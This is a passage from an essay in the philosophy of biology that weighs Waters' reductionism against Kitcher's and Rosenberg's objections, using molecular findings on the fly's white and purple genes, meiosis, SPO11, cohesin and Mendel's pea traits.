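The *white* gene affects much more than eyes. Ferreiro and colleagues note that the same transporters work in nerve cells, which use tryptophan to make serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between cells. This suggests that white-eyed flies should behave differently, and many researchers have reported that they do. But most of them compared white-eyed and red-eyed stocks that had bred separately for years, so many other genes may have differed too.

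Rickle, Sudhakar and colleagues (2025), in *More than meets the eye*, dealt with this by breeding a working *white* gene into a white-eyed stock. They mated red-eyed females to males of that stock, picked red-eyed daughters, and repeated the cross for ten generations. Each round halves the chance that a gene on another chromosome still comes from the original red-eyed line, so after ten rounds only one or two such genes in a thousand would come from it. They then compared red-eyed and white-eyed flies that were otherwise almost identical.

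Many differences remained. The white-eyed flies slept less and climbed worse, the males stored less fat, and mated females laid more eggs at three and four weeks of age. In the flies' heads, 1,312 genes in males and 1,752 in females differed in how actively the cells transcribed them. The two groups did not differ in lifespan or in how far apart the flies stayed from one another, although earlier comparisons had found differences in both. Rickle and colleagues attribute the earlier lifespan findings to genetic background. They tested only one version of the working gene in one stock, and DNA close to *white* may still have differed, so some of the remaining effects could be due to neighbouring genes.

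Waters' condition that genetic explanations hold only in given populations is therefore a substantial one. Almost any laboratory stock was uniform enough for studying eye colour, but separately kept stocks were not uniform enough for studying lifespan, and researchers who ignored the genetic background attributed effects to *white* that it did not have.

The same point is even clearer in other species. Khan, Reichelt and Heckel (2017), in *Functional analysis of the ABCs of eye color in Helicoverpa armigera*, disabled the corresponding genes in a moth. Embryos with no working *white* died. Losing *scarlet* gave the adults yellow eyes, and losing *brown* had no visible effect. In a flour beetle, blocking *scarlet* alone turns the eyes white, according to *Functional analysis of the ATP-binding cassette (ABC) transporter gene family*. Rosenberg was right that no manageable rule leads from a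 type of DNA to a trait. Waters doesn't need such a rule, because his claims that differences in a gene cause differences in a trait specify the organisms in which they hold.

### Finding the DNA of a classical gene

If Rosenberg were right about what it takes to connect the classical and molecular gene concepts, biologists could match a classical eye-colour gene to its DNA only by describing the pathways to the trait. Grant and colleagues matched four such genes by other means.

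One of the four was *chocolate*, a mutation that Sturtevant first described. Grant and colleagues crossed *chocolate* flies with flies that lacked known pieces of the X chromosome. If the missing piece includes the gene, a daughter who inherits both chromosomes has no normal copy and shows the mutant eye colour. These crosses narrowed the search to a region of 47,800 nucleotide pairs with three candidate genes. In the mutant flies, only one of the three had a change that would alter its protein, a single G replaced by a T, which puts the wrong amino acid at one position. Mutant flies given a normal copy of that gene had normal eyes.

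At every step they compared flies that differed and set aside the rest of the machinery that produces eye colour. They even identified the gene *red Malpighian tubules* (named after the fly's equivalent of kidneys) without knowing what its protein does.

Another of the four was *maroon*, which, like *garnet*, gives eyes that Morgan could hardly tell from purple ones. The *maroon* gene specifies part of a protein complex that helps compartments inside the cell fuse, and *garnet* specifies part of a different complex, which sorts material for transport. The colours look alike although the defects are in different complexes, as we would expect from Sturtevant's picture of many genes behind one colour.

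In 1990 Waters predicted that, with enough experimental ingenuity, biologists could find the DNA of the genes Morgan's group mapped. Researchers had just found the DNA of the gene behind Mendel's wrinkled peas. Grant and colleagues add that in 2016 many classical fly genes still hadn't been matched to the DNA sequence, so the prediction was far from fulfilled. But the obstacle was the labour of mapping, not the one Rosenberg described.

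### Does "gene" need a molecular definition?

Some antireductionists start from definitions instead of traits. They reason that if molecular biology explains how classical genes behave, it should provide a purely chemical definition of a classical gene. "A short stretch of DNA" is too broad, since most short stretches are not genes. "A stretch that the cell transcribes into RNA" leaves out stretches that make a difference by regulating their neighbours without being transcribed themselves.

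The first of Waters' two answers is to accept a disjunctive definition, which lists alternatives joined by "or". A classical gene is then a stretch of DNA that codes for a polypeptide, or one that controls the transcription of a neighbouring stretch, or something else that biologists have yet to add. In 1990 he claimed only that biologists were making progress on the list, not that it was complete.

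With enough entries, a list like this could define anything, so it is acceptable only if each entry comes with an account of how a difference in that kind of DNA makes a difference to the organism. Biologists have such an account for coding and regulatory stretches. But defining classical genes by a list means accepting that they have no common fine structure. Rosenberg still accepted this even after molecular research on how embryos develop had turned him against the antireductionist consensus.

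The other answer is that research never needed an exact definition. Molecular biologists treated a classical gene as a "relatively short segment of DNA that functions as a biochemical unit", and this was enough for them to explain many inheritance patterns. Waters thinks philosophers spent too much time arguing about the form of definitions and too little asking whether the explanations worked. The history supports him, though "functions as a biochemical unit" is too vague to help decide doubtful cases.

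He makes a better point in a footnote. Deriving a law about genes does not require a full definition, as Hull and Kitcher had themselves admitted. Let $G$ stand for "is a classical gene", $D$ for "is a segment of DNA", and $K$ for some way of behaving. Then

$$\forall x\,(Gx \rightarrow Dx), \quad \forall x\,(Dx \rightarrow Kx) \quad \text{together entail} \quad \forall x\,(Gx \rightarrow Kx).$$

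If all genes are segments of DNA, and all segments of DNA behave in a certain way, then all genes behave in that way, even though most segments are not genes.

### Kitcher's demand for a structural definition

Kitcher returned to the question of definition in *The Hegemony of Molecular Biology* (1999), with Waters' work in mind. He compares two statements from classical genetics. The first is that people with two copies of the sickle-cell allele suffer crises when oxygen is low. Biologists can go a long way towards deriving this from chemistry, because they need only the DNA sequences of particular alleles. The second is that genes on different chromosomes, or far enough apart on the same one, assort independently. This statement is about genes in general, so he thinks deriving it would require a general definition, of the form "$x$ is a gene if and only if $x$ is ...".

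He adds that the definition must be structural, meaning that it must identify genes by the molecules they consist of. The laws of chemistry apply to molecules because of their structure, so a chemist could derive nothing from a definition based only on what genes do. Kitcher rejects Waters' 1994 proposal, which replaced the loose specification with a more exact concept of the molecular gene, because that concept still depends on what the DNA does.

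Biologists had no structural definition of a gene, although Kitcher points out that those searching new genome sequences would have loved to have one. The best they could do was look for long stretches between a "start" triplet and a "stop" triplet, then check whether the cell made a matching RNA. Some genes come in separated pieces, some overlap or lie inside others, and some have lost the regions that regulate them. For doubtful cases, biologists relied on conventions, which sometimes varied between studies.

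This argument fails for independent assortment, and Waters' footnote shows why. Segments of DNA on different chromosomes assort independently whether or not they are genes. Genes are segments of DNA (or, in some viruses, RNA), as Kitcher grants in the same passage. The law about genes therefore follows without anyone having to say which segments are genes. Kitcher's own explanation of the law, a few pages later, is about "small segments" of paired objects and does not define a gene either. Chemistry may or may not be able to explain why the segments assort this way, but the lack of a definition has no bearing on that question.

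He has a stronger case about inferences that run the other way. When a breeder sees a 3:1 ratio and concludes that the plants differ in a gene, one needs to know what would make a piece of DNA count as a gene, not just that genes are made of DNA. Waters offers his unfinished list and his loose phrase, but both refer to what the DNA does, so he has not met the demand for a structural definition.

Waters probably doesn't need to define genes by structure alone. Kitcher himself observes that molecular biologists constantly describe molecules by what they do. For example, they say that the enzyme that builds RNA "associates" with DNA, although no general structural rule fixes how close the two must come. Kitcher and Sylvia Culp had earlier concluded that molecular biology cannot be reduced even to itself if the reducing science may describe only structure. By that standard, neither the theory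 of transcription nor classical genetics would be reducible. But Waters claimed that molecular biology as biologists practise it explains classical genetics, and biologists routinely define things by function. A reductionist who wants to derive a general account of genes from chemistry alone does need the structural definition Kitcher asks for, and in 1999 nobody had one.

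## The objection that molecular detail explains nothing more

Kitcher argued in 1984 that even if biologists could match every classical gene to its DNA, this would not improve the explanation of inheritance, because the best explanation is about chromosomes and does not depend on what they are made of. He called the molecular facts "gory details", and the objection is still known by that name. He was willing to suppose that someone could derive the laws of classical genetics from chemistry, as Nagel required, but he denied that the derivation would explain them.

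In *Conceptual Issues in Evolutionary Biology*, Sober (2006) printed three consecutive papers on this question: Kitcher's, Waters' 1990 reply, and one of his own.

### Why genes on different chromosomes assort independently

Kitcher's example is the rule that genes on different chromosomes pass to the gametes independently. They do so because the members of each chromosome pair separate, and which member of one pair reaches a gamete does not affect which member of another pair does. This explanation is complete without mentioning DNA.

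One can go on to ask why the pairs separate independently. They do so because the spindle, the system of threads that pulls chromosomes apart, does not send all the father's chromosomes one way and all the mother's the other. One can then ask how the spindle forms, and the answer may involve chemistry. Kitcher thinks these are all good questions, but that each needs its own answer. Adding the spindle's chemistry to the answer to the first question makes that answer worse, because it hides the one fact about the spindle that matters.

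A reductionist could reply that this is only a problem for human readers, and that a cleverer being could follow the molecular account without getting lost. Kitcher responds that the chromosome-level explanation works by putting meiosis in a class of processes in which paired things separate and one of each pair goes to each destination. He calls these PS-processes, for pair separation. Sorting pairs of gloves into two boxes, with a coin toss to decide which glove goes in which box, is also a PS-process, and the gloves will show the same ratios as the genes. Any kind of bond can hold the partners together, and electromagnetic forces, nuclear forces or gravity could pull them apart. Since PS-processes have no molecular structure in common, even a cleverer being could not learn from a molecular derivation that genes have this distribution because meiosis is a PS-process.

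This objection draws on Kitcher's view that to explain is to unify, which means deriving many different facts from a few patterns of reasoning. He thinks classical genetics consists more of such patterns than of laws. A geneticist hypothesizes how many loci matter, which traits go with which genotypes, where the genes lie and which individuals have them, and then computes what offspring to expect. The same procedure works for flies, maize and bread mould. Kitcher thinks his argument also succeeds if explaining means citing laws or causally relevant properties.

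The definition of a PS-process needs a small correction. Pairing and separation guarantee that each gamete gets one member of every pair, but not that the pairs separate independently. If all the chromosomes inherited from the father always went to the same side, meiosis would still fit the definition. Ignoring crossing over, a fly with four pairs would then make two kinds of gamete instead of $2^4 = 16$. Kitcher includes independence in his account of meiosis, so it is easy to add to the definition.

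### Is meiosis one process or many?

Waters replies that nothing in biology suggests the diversity Kitcher describes. No known species, for example, separates its chromosomes by gravity. The class of PS-processes looks varied only because it includes imaginary ones, so Kitcher has not shown that the chromosome-level account unifies any real cases that a molecular biologist would have to treat separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and calls the molecular mechanisms "remarkably uniform" from yeast to human beings.

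That is true of much of meiosis. The same protein, SPO11, starts crossing over in most species, and another, REC8, helps to hold chromosomes together in organisms as different as yeast and worms, according to *A noncanonical meiotic cohesin complex associates with specific MCM complexes*. But the fruit fly is an exception, which complicates an argument about Morgan's genetics. In female flies, as in most animals, crossovers keep matched chromosomes together until they separate. Males have no crossing over. Kabakci, Reichle and colleagues (2022), in *Homologous chromosomes are stably conjoined for Drosophila male meiosis I by SUM*, studied three proteins that males use instead, which probably form clusters and tie the partners together by binding to the DNA of both. If a male lacks any one of the three, his paired chromosomes come apart early and move at random. Females lacking one are unaffected.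 Male and female flies therefore use different molecules to hold their chromosomes together, but genes on different chromosomes assort independently in both sexes.

Species also differ in how they ensure that every chromosome pair has a crossover. Jones, Kleckner and Zickler (2024), in *Meiosis through three centuries*, report that in one grasshopper only 4 of 25,120 pairs lacked one. Most species have few crossovers per pair and regulate where they occur. Fission yeast does not regulate the spacing of its crossovers, but it has about 10 to 20 per pair. If they fall at random with an average of ten, the chance that a pair has none is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000, so having many crossovers can achieve the same result as regulating them.

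So Kitcher has real examples, though less dramatic ones than gravity. They do not fully support his argument, because the fly's male and female systems both rely on an enzyme called separase, which releases the chromosomes by cutting one of the proteins that hold them together. In males this protein is UNO, part of which resembles the protein that separase cuts in ordinary meiosis. Kabakci and colleagues replaced UNO's separase cutting site with one that a plant-virus enzyme recognises, and the virus enzyme could then release the chromosomes in living flies. A biologist can cover both sexes by saying that proteins hold partner chromosomes together until separase cuts one of the proteins.

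This supports another of Waters' replies, that molecular biologists can abstract and idealise just as classical geneticists do, so they do not have to list every difference between species in every explanation. But if they leave out enough detail to include the gloves, their explanation no longer mentions molecules and is the same as Kitcher's. Kitcher saw this, and wrote in a footnote that the issue is whether the PS-processes that molecules carry out form a class that a molecular biologist could characterise. They may well form one if we consider only meiosis as it occurs in known organisms. His argument is much stronger if an explanation must also cover processes that could have occurred but did not.

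### Dominance as a test case

Waters suggests that dominance would have been a better example for Kitcher. Classical geneticists reason in the same way about every dominant allele, but the molecular causes vary widely. Kitcher describes sickle-cell anaemia, in which faulty haemoglobin forms long fibres that deform the blood cells. People with one normal allele are healthy because they have enough normal haemoglobin to delay the formation of these fibres.

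In some forms of brittle bone disease, one normal allele is not enough. Each molecule of the main collagen in bone contains two copies of a particular chain. If half of these chains are faulty, the share of molecules with at least one faulty chain is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{3}{4},$$

so the disease allele is dominant. If unity made an explanation better, the classical account would be the best explanation of both cases, since it treats them alike. Waters finds this hard to accept, and most people would probably agree. Anyone who wants to know why a single normal allele protects against one disease and not the other has to look at the proteins.

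Kitcher has a fairly good answer, though. He says that a newer theory can explain a premise of the older one, which he calls explanatory extension, without improving the older theory's own explanations. Molecular detail is needed to explain why purple is recessive, but one needs to know only that it is recessive to explain why all the offspring in Bridges' first cross had red eyes. So the molecular account of dominance goes deeper than Bridges' explanation, but that does not show that his explanation was missing anything.

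### What the Holliday model adds

Crossing over is a harder case for Kitcher. His example concerns genes on different chromosomes, but much of the work of Morgan's group was on linked genes. Through a microscope, as Waters points out, one can see little more than that matched chromosomes wrap round each other and exchange segments. In 1964 Robin Holliday proposed a way in which DNA could do this:

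1. Two matching double helices, one from each chromosome, lie side by side.
2. An enzyme cuts one strand of each helix at the same place.
3. The cut ends come away from their old partners. Each crosses to the other helix and pairs with the complementary strand there.
4. Enzymes join the crossed strands to the ends they meet. The helices are now linked, and each has a short stretch with one strand from either parent.
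5. The crossing point slides along as more of each strand changes partner, which lengthens the mixed stretches.
6. The linked structure rotates, and two more cuts separate the helices. If an enzyme cuts the strands that crossed over, both chromosomes keep their original ends and have only a mixed patch in the middle. If it cuts the other two strands, the chromosomes exchange everything beyond the crossing point.

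The first outcome would leave the genes purple and vestigial in their original arrangement. The second, if it occurred between the two genes, would produce the recombinant flies in Bridges' testcross.

Holliday's model also explains gene conversion, which a simple exchange of segments does not. In some fungi the four products of a meiosis stay together in a sac, so geneticists can examine all of them. If chromosomes only exchanged segments, a fungus with alleles A and a would always produce two of each. In gene conversion, it produces three of one and one of the other. In Holliday's model, the two strands in a mixed stretch may come from different alleles and fail to match. The cell can repair the mismatch by changing one strand to fit the other. If it repairs both mixed stretches in favour of A, the sac contains three A and one a. Holliday proposed the model to explain gene conversion, and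 the explanation depends on DNA having two strands.

Biologists have since replaced the second step. Crossing over begins when SPO11 cuts both strands of one helix. The cell repairs most of these breaks without making a crossover, according to *The functional organisation of the centromere and kinetochore during meiosis*.

### The molecular account of meiosis since 1990

Waters predicted in 1990 that it was "just a matter of time" before molecular biology explained how chromosomes pair and separate. He was largely right about separation. Before meiosis, the cell copies each chromosome, and a ring-shaped group of proteins called cohesin holds the two copies together. A crossover joins one of these copies to a copy of the matching chromosome. The cohesin beyond the crossover then keeps the matching chromosomes connected while the spindle pulls on the pair from both sides.

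Separase then cuts REC8, a part of cohesin, along the chromosome arms, which lets the partner chromosomes separate. In this first division, the cohesin near the centromere, where the spindle attaches, is protected from separase. In the second division, separase cuts that cohesin too, and the copies of each chromosome separate, as described in *Eliminating separase inhibition reveals absence of robust cohesin protection*.

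This account explains failures as well as successes. *Hybrid female sterility due to cohesin protection errors in mouse oocytes* describes eggs from crosses between mouse species. Some chromosome pairs that should have separated in the first division were still together in the second, and REC8 remained along the chromosomes where eggs of the pure species had lost it. An embryo from such an egg would have three copies of a chromosome and would die. Someone looking only at chromosomes could see that the pairs had not separated, but could not explain why.

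Biologists took longer to understand how SPO11 cuts DNA. They had identified the protein in the 1990s, but nobody could make it cut DNA in a test tube until three groups published successful experiments in February 2025. Oger and Claeys Bouuaert (2025), in *SPO11 dimers are sufficient to catalyse DNA double-strand breaks in vitro*, produced mouse SPO11 in insect cells, purified it and mixed it with metal ions and small rings of DNA. The purified SPO11 cut the DNA without any of the other proteins it needs in a living mouse.

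They also showed that two copies of SPO11 must join before either can cut. Each cutting site combines a particular amino acid from one copy with a metal-binding pocket from the other. One mutant lacked the amino acid and another had a defective pocket, and neither cut DNA by itself. When the researchers mixed the two mutants, some pairs had one working site and one with both defects. These pairs cut a single strand, as predicted.

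Copies of SPO11 join only weakly, so cutting depends on how crowded they are. At one concentration of DNA, 60 nanomolar SPO11 made no detectable cuts, and complete cutting within two hours required 500 nanomolar. Adding more DNA reduced the cutting, presumably because the copies spread out and met less often. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstitution of SPO11-dependent double-strand break formation*, found the same weak joining in SPO11 bound to its partner protein TOP6BL, and got more cutting when they forced the copies together. They propose that this weakness protects the cell, because DNA breaks are dangerous and SPO11 that cannot easily pair up will cut only where other proteins gather it. Yeast seems to work similarly, though Aït Bella, Survi and colleagues (2026), in *Dimerization of the S. cerevisiae Spo11 core complex*, found that living cells still made breaks after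 mutations weakened the joining further. Other proteins probably compensate for the weaker joining.

Waters' prediction is still only partly fulfilled for chromosome pairing, because biologists understand less about how matching chromosomes find each other. In many species, cells attach the ends of chromosomes or other fixed points to the edge of the nucleus, which reduces a search through a volume to a search over a surface, and then move the chromosomes rapidly. Many organisms recognise the right partner through the repair of SPO11's breaks, but many others can pair chromosomes without this repair, as *Meiotic pairing through barcode-like satellite DNA repeats* explains. Wheat is especially puzzling because its nucleus contains several sets of similar chromosomes and about a thousand times as much DNA as that of budding yeast, yet its meiosis is not dramatically slower. *A journey through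 wheat meiosis* treats this as evidence that chromosomes do not find their partners by comparing DNA sequences alone.

### Nagel's informal signs, and the splintering argument

Besides his formal conditions, Nagel described two signs that a reduction is worth having. It should reveal connections between things that seemed unrelated, and it should lead to new experimental laws that fit the facts better than the old ones. In 1990, Waters thought both were appearing.

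He was right about the first. He mentioned links among recombination, DNA copying and DNA repair, and later work has added stranger ones. SPO11 evolved from part of an enzyme that changes the coiling of DNA by cutting it, passing another stretch through the gap and resealing the cut. The protein that separase cuts in male flies probably derives from a relative of cohesin.

The evidence on the second sign is mixed. In mice, a protein called PRDM9 largely determines where SPO11 cuts by binding to particular DNA sequences. This is more precise than anything a breeder could have inferred. Waters also hoped that biochemistry would explain interference, the tendency of one crossover to prevent others nearby. But Jones and colleagues report that interference depends on the physical distance between crossovers along the chromosome, measured in thousandths of a millimetre, and not on the number of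 DNA units between them. The better law is about the chromosome as a physical object, as Kitcher would have expected.

Waters also considers an argument that he found only hinted at in the literature. On this argument, molecular biology might explain all of classical genetics, but in pieces that belong to separate theories, so no single theory would reduce it. Waters calls this splintering. He answers that molecular biology consists of many models that share the same chemistry and physics, and was never divided into neat theories. He also doubts that classical genetics was only about transmission, since its practitioners debated questions such as why a gene's effect can depend on its position.

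The account of meiosis draws on studies of enzymes, cohesin and the spindle. This counts against the view that a single theory of DNA would explain inheritance, but Waters claimed only that molecular biology as a whole would explain it.

Kitcher's related argument, that explanation does not always run from the molecules upwards, is harder to answer. For example, if a mutation changes the shape of cells in an embryo's limb, some cells may no longer touch. A signal then fails to reach certain genes, which stay inactive, and the limb develops abnormally. The gap between the cells explains why the genes are inactive.

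Meiosis itself contains an example. The cell keeps separase inactive until the spindle has attached to every chromosome pair from both sides and is pulling on it. Explaining why separase started cutting when it did requires mentioning how the chromosomes were arranged. A reductionist can say that the arrangement consists of molecules and that other molecules detect it, but the explanation depends on the fact that no pair was still unattached, and many different arrangements of molecules would satisfy that.

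### Generality and depth

In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) traces Kitcher's style of argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought the shapes explained this and that a description of every particle would be a terrible explanation, or none at all.

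Sober disagrees. The colour of the peg explains nothing, because it doesn't affect whether the peg fits. The particles do affect it, and although a description of them contains more than most people want to know, "there is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all". He thinks that generality and depth are competing qualities in an explanation, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. Unification is a good reason to believe a theory, but once we accept both accounts as true, he says, choosing between them is a matter of taste.

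He also shows that details can change the probabilities. Suppose a condition $P$ can come about in two ways, $A_1$ and $A_2$. The probability of an outcome $Q$ is then an average:

$$\Pr(Q \mid P) = \Pr(Q \mid A_1)\Pr(A_1 \mid P) + \Pr(Q \mid A_2)\Pr(A_2 \mid P).$$

The fly shows how much such an average can hide. Let $P$ be the successful pairing and separation of chromosomes in a fly with the genotype pr vg/+ +, and let $Q$ be a gamete in which purple and vestigial have recombined. Bridges' figure for females was 10.7 per cent, and for males it is zero. With equal numbers of each sex the average is about 5.4 per cent, which is wrong for both. Anyone who groups the sexes together because both carry out a PS-process loses something that matters to a breeder. (Morgan's group discovered this difference by breeding flies, so the extra detail need not be molecular.)

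Sober is right that Kitcher cannot show the more general explanation to be better in every respect. But Sober treats too much as a matter of taste. Once someone has asked a definite question, which details affect the answer is a matter of fact. Suppose the question is why genes on different chromosomes assort independently. They would stop doing so if the pairs always lined up with the father's chromosomes on the same side, but it makes no difference whether crossovers or the three proteins of male flies hold the pairs together. Kitcher's explanation is a complete answer to that question, so this part of his argument holds. He is also right that facts about larger structures sometimes explain facts about molecules.

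His conclusion that molecular biology therefore fails to explain the laws of inheritance does not hold. The chromosome-level explanation assumes that paired chromosomes stay together and then separate, and biologists can now explain in some detail why they do. In the hybrid mice, the pairs sometimes don't separate, and then the rule that each gamete gets one member of every pair fails. To explain why the rule holds in one mouse and fails in another, biologists have to look at what happened to the cohesin.

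## How molecular biology explains a gene difference

Cohesin, SPO11 and the spindle help explain the first stage of Bridges' reasoning, in which he traced alleles through the eggs. In the second stage, where he inferred eye colour from the alleles, he had to assume that flies with two copies of pr have purple eyes.

Waters' positive claim is about this second stage. Two alleles of a classical gene differ in their DNA sequence, and this difference affects how the cell expresses one or more molecular genes (makes RNA and protein from them). This changes some process in the cell and eventually the trait. At every step, one difference explains another against a constant background.

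### Genes for sequences

In Waters' analysis a molecular gene is always a gene for something, namely the order of the units in some molecule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his definition with four variables:

$$\langle n, l, p, c \rangle$$

Here $p$ is a product the cell makes from DNA, either an RNA or a polypeptide, $l$ is its linear sequence, and $c$ is the cellular context, such as the cell's type and stage of development. The gene $n$ is the nucleotide sequence that determines $l$ in $p$ in context $c$. It is usually DNA and must be able to replicate.

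Waters designed the definition to deal with complications like introns. In plants and animals, the first RNA that a cell copies from a gene often contains stretches, called introns, that the cell cuts out before translation. The cell joins together the remaining pieces, called exons. Biologists sometimes count the introns as part of the gene and sometimes don't. On Waters' analysis this is consistent, because they are talking about different products. If $p$ is the first, uncut RNA, the gene includes the introns. If $p$ is the polypeptide, the gene consists of the exons alone, and is therefore in several pieces.

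His example of a harder case is troponin T, a protein that helps control muscle contraction. The uncut RNA contains two alternative exons, and a muscle cell keeps one or the other, so the protein has two forms.

| Product | DNA that counts as the gene for its sequence |
|---|---|
| Uncut RNA | the whole transcribed stretch, with introns and both alternative exons |
| First form of the protein | the shared exons and the first alternative exon |
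| Second form of the protein | the shared exons and the second alternative exon |

The DNA thus contains one gene for the uncut RNA and two overlapping genes for the proteins. This is a simplification, because rat muscle cells can also keep or drop each of five other exons. The same DNA could therefore yield up to $2^5 \times 2 = 64$ proteins, each with its own gene on Waters' definition.

The definition also covers genes for RNA that the cell never translates. Biologists routinely speak of such genes, but a common textbook definition excludes them by requiring that a gene code for a polypeptide.

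### Classical genes that are not molecular genes

A stretch of DNA can be a classical gene without being a molecular gene, and vice versa. The standard example is the control of lactose digestion in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out around 1960. In *Just How Messy Is the World?*, Baxter uses it against Waters. A short stretch of DNA called the operator lies next to the genes for the digestive enzymes. When there is no lactose, a repressor protein binds to the operator and prevents transcription. When lactose is present, it binds to the repressor, which then comes off the operator, and the cell starts making the enzymes.

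A mutation in the operator can stop the repressor from binding, so the bacterium makes the enzymes all the time. Geneticists can follow this difference from one generation to the next and map it, just as Bridges mapped purple, so the operator qualifies as a classical gene. But it does not determine the order of amino acids in the enzymes or any other protein. There is no $l$ and $p$ for which the operator is $n$, so it is not a molecular gene.

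The gene *brown* in the moth that Khan and colleagues studied is an example of the reverse. It determines the sequence of a protein, which makes it a molecular gene, but moths without a working copy looked normal, so a breeder watching for changes in eye colour would not have found it.

Waters can therefore claim only that a classical gene difference *affects the expression* of molecular genes. The stronger claim, that it is always a difference *in* a molecular gene, would be false.

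### Mendel's wrinkled peas

One trait Mendel followed in his pea plants was whether the seeds were round or wrinkled. Wrinkled is recessive, and geneticists call its allele r and the round allele R.

In 1988 Alison Smith found that wrinkled peas lack starch-branching enzyme, according to John Innes Centre's *A history of wrinkled-seeded research in pea*. By 1990 Madan Bhattacharyya, Smith and others had identified the gene. Iowa State University's *Molecular basis of two traits studied by Mendel* (2023) describes how they used an antibody that recognises the enzyme. They searched a collection of DNA copies made from pea RNA for one that yielded a protein the antibody would bind to. That gave them a piece of the gene, which they could compare in the two kinds of pea. In wrinkled peas, about 800 extra nucleotides interrupt the coding sequence. The insertion resembles a transposon, a piece of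 DNA that can move from one place in the chromosomes to another. As expected, the RNA from the interrupted gene is longer than normal.

Plants store sugar as starch, and the enzyme adds branches to the starch molecules as they grow. An embryo without the enzyme makes less starch, so sucrose builds up in its cells. The cells then take in more water by osmosis, and the young seed swells. When the seed dries at maturity, it loses more of its volume than a round pea does, and its coat wrinkles because it is now too large. One working allele supplies enough enzyme to prevent this, which is why R is dominant.

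In Waters' terms, $p$ is the enzyme, $c$ is a cell in a developing pea embryo, and the insertion changes $n$ and therefore $l$. The case fits his account very well. Mendel's explanation of his ratios is still correct, and biologists can now also explain why rr seeds are wrinkled, the one thing his explanation took for granted.

This explanation does not apply to every wrinkled pea, though. *Genetic variation controlling wrinkled seed phenotypes in Pisum* reports a search for other causes in a collection of pea lines. All but two of the wrinkled lines had either the known mutation at r or a mutation in a second gene, rb. So "wrinkled" does not refer to a single piece of DNA. The difference between two particular lines still has a definite cause, and the r mutation is the most likely one for the peas that Mendel could have bought.

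### The purple mutation

A fly makes its red eye pigments from GTP, a small molecule that cells also use for building RNA. An enzyme converts GTP into an intermediate, and a second enzyme, PTP synthase, converts this into another. The pathway then branches. Some branches lead to the red pigments, while another leads to a helper molecule called BH4, which several other enzymes need in order to work. *Biosynthesis of Pteridines in Insects* identifies *purple* as the gene that codes for PTP synthase. (The White transporter described earlier brings in raw material for the same pigments.)

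In *Structure and expression of wild-type and suppressible alleles of the Drosophila purple gene*, Kim, Kim and colleagues found that an allele called purple-bw has a long piece of mobile DNA inserted in one of the gene's introns. The cell cuts out that intron along with the insertion, so the enzyme, PTP synthase, should have its normal sequence. The fly makes two RNAs from the gene, one in most of the body and one in the head at about the time the eyes gain their colour. The insertion reduces the head RNA more than tenfold and hardly affects the other. With little of the head RNA, the eye has too little PTP synthase and makes too little red pigment.

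Bridges' own allele probably works in a similar way. *Mechanism of suppression in Drosophila melanogaster* cites measurements of both alleles in flies that also had a mutation removing the brown pigments. These flies had 20 to 30 per cent of the normal enzyme activity. Their eyes were orange, but would have been white if purple had removed all the red pigments. Flies with more damaging alleles have less than 10 per cent of the normal activity and die if both copies are of this kind. Kim and colleagues suggest that they die because they lack BH4.

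The molecular account also explains an effect of the genetic background. Mutations in another gene, *suppressor of sable*, give purple flies normal-looking eyes. Kim and colleagues found that such a mutation restores the head RNA in purple-bw flies, presumably because the protein from the normal *suppressor of sable* gene interferes with RNA that contains the insertion. In the notation used for the difference principle, replacing + with pr changes the eye colour when $b$ includes the normal *suppressor of sable* gene, but not when $b$ includes one of these mutations.

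BH4 also affects appetite. *A fat-derived metabolite regulates a peptidergic feeding circuit in Drosophila* reports that flies need *purple* in their fat tissue, not their eyes, to regulate how much they eat. Adding BH4 to the diet reduced feeding in all the flies tested, but much more in *purple* mutants than in flies with a normal gene. So Morgan was right to treat a visible trait as only an index of the gene.

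Purple supports Waters less neatly than the wrinkled pea does. It fits his general claim, since a difference in DNA affects the expression of a molecular gene. But his definition of the molecular gene is about what determines a sequence, and here the enzyme's sequence does not differ. The explanation depends on how much RNA the fly makes and how it processes that RNA, which the ⟨n, l, p, c⟩ analysis does little to explain.

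### The seven traits in 2025

Mendel studied seven traits in detail. Biologists had characterised the genes behind four of them well before *Mendel* (Sussmilch, Ross and Reid, 2022) reviewed candidates for the other three. One reason for the delay was that mutations in different genes can produce similar plants, so nobody knew for certain which genes Mendel had worked with.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic and genetic insights into Mendel's pea genes*, studied all seven. They sequenced 697 pea lines, most of them from a collection at the John Innes Centre in Norwich, and catalogued 154.8 million positions where a single nucleotide varied. They grew the plants at sites in England and China and recorded their traits. They then looked for places in the DNA where lines with one form of a trait tended to differ from lines with the other. This identified the right regions, but they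 contained too many genes, so the researchers narrowed down the candidates by crossing plants and testing particular genes.

| Trait | Difference in DNA | What the affected gene codes for |
|---|---|---|
| Round or wrinkled seed | insertion in the last exon | starch-branching enzyme |
| Yellow or green seed | insertion, or deletion of 408 nucleotides in a control region | enzyme that starts breaking down chlorophyll |
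| Purple or white flower | usually one nucleotide changed at the edge of an intron | protein that controls pigment genes |
| Tall or short plant | one nucleotide changed, which changes one amino acid | enzyme that makes a growth hormone |
| Green or yellow pod | deletion of about 100,000 nucleotides beside the gene | enzyme that makes chlorophyll |
| Inflated or constricted pod | early stop signal in one gene, or probably an insertion near another | signalling peptide, or protein that controls other genes |
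| Flowers along the stem or bunched at the top | deletion of 5 nucleotides in an exon | receptor in the growing tip |

The white-flower mutation alters a protein through a change at the edge of an intron. According to *Identification of Mendel's White Flower Character*, it replaces a G with an A where the cell should start cutting out the intron, so the cell makes an RNA with an early stop signal. Feng and colleagues also found a rare line in which a second mutation had moved the intron's boundary and restored the purple flowers.

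Green is dominant in pods but recessive in seeds. Classical geneticists could only record this difference, but molecular biology explains it. The pod mutation interferes with making chlorophyll, the green pigment, so one normal allele keeps the pod green. The seed mutation interferes with breaking chlorophyll down, so one normal allele is enough to turn the seed yellow.

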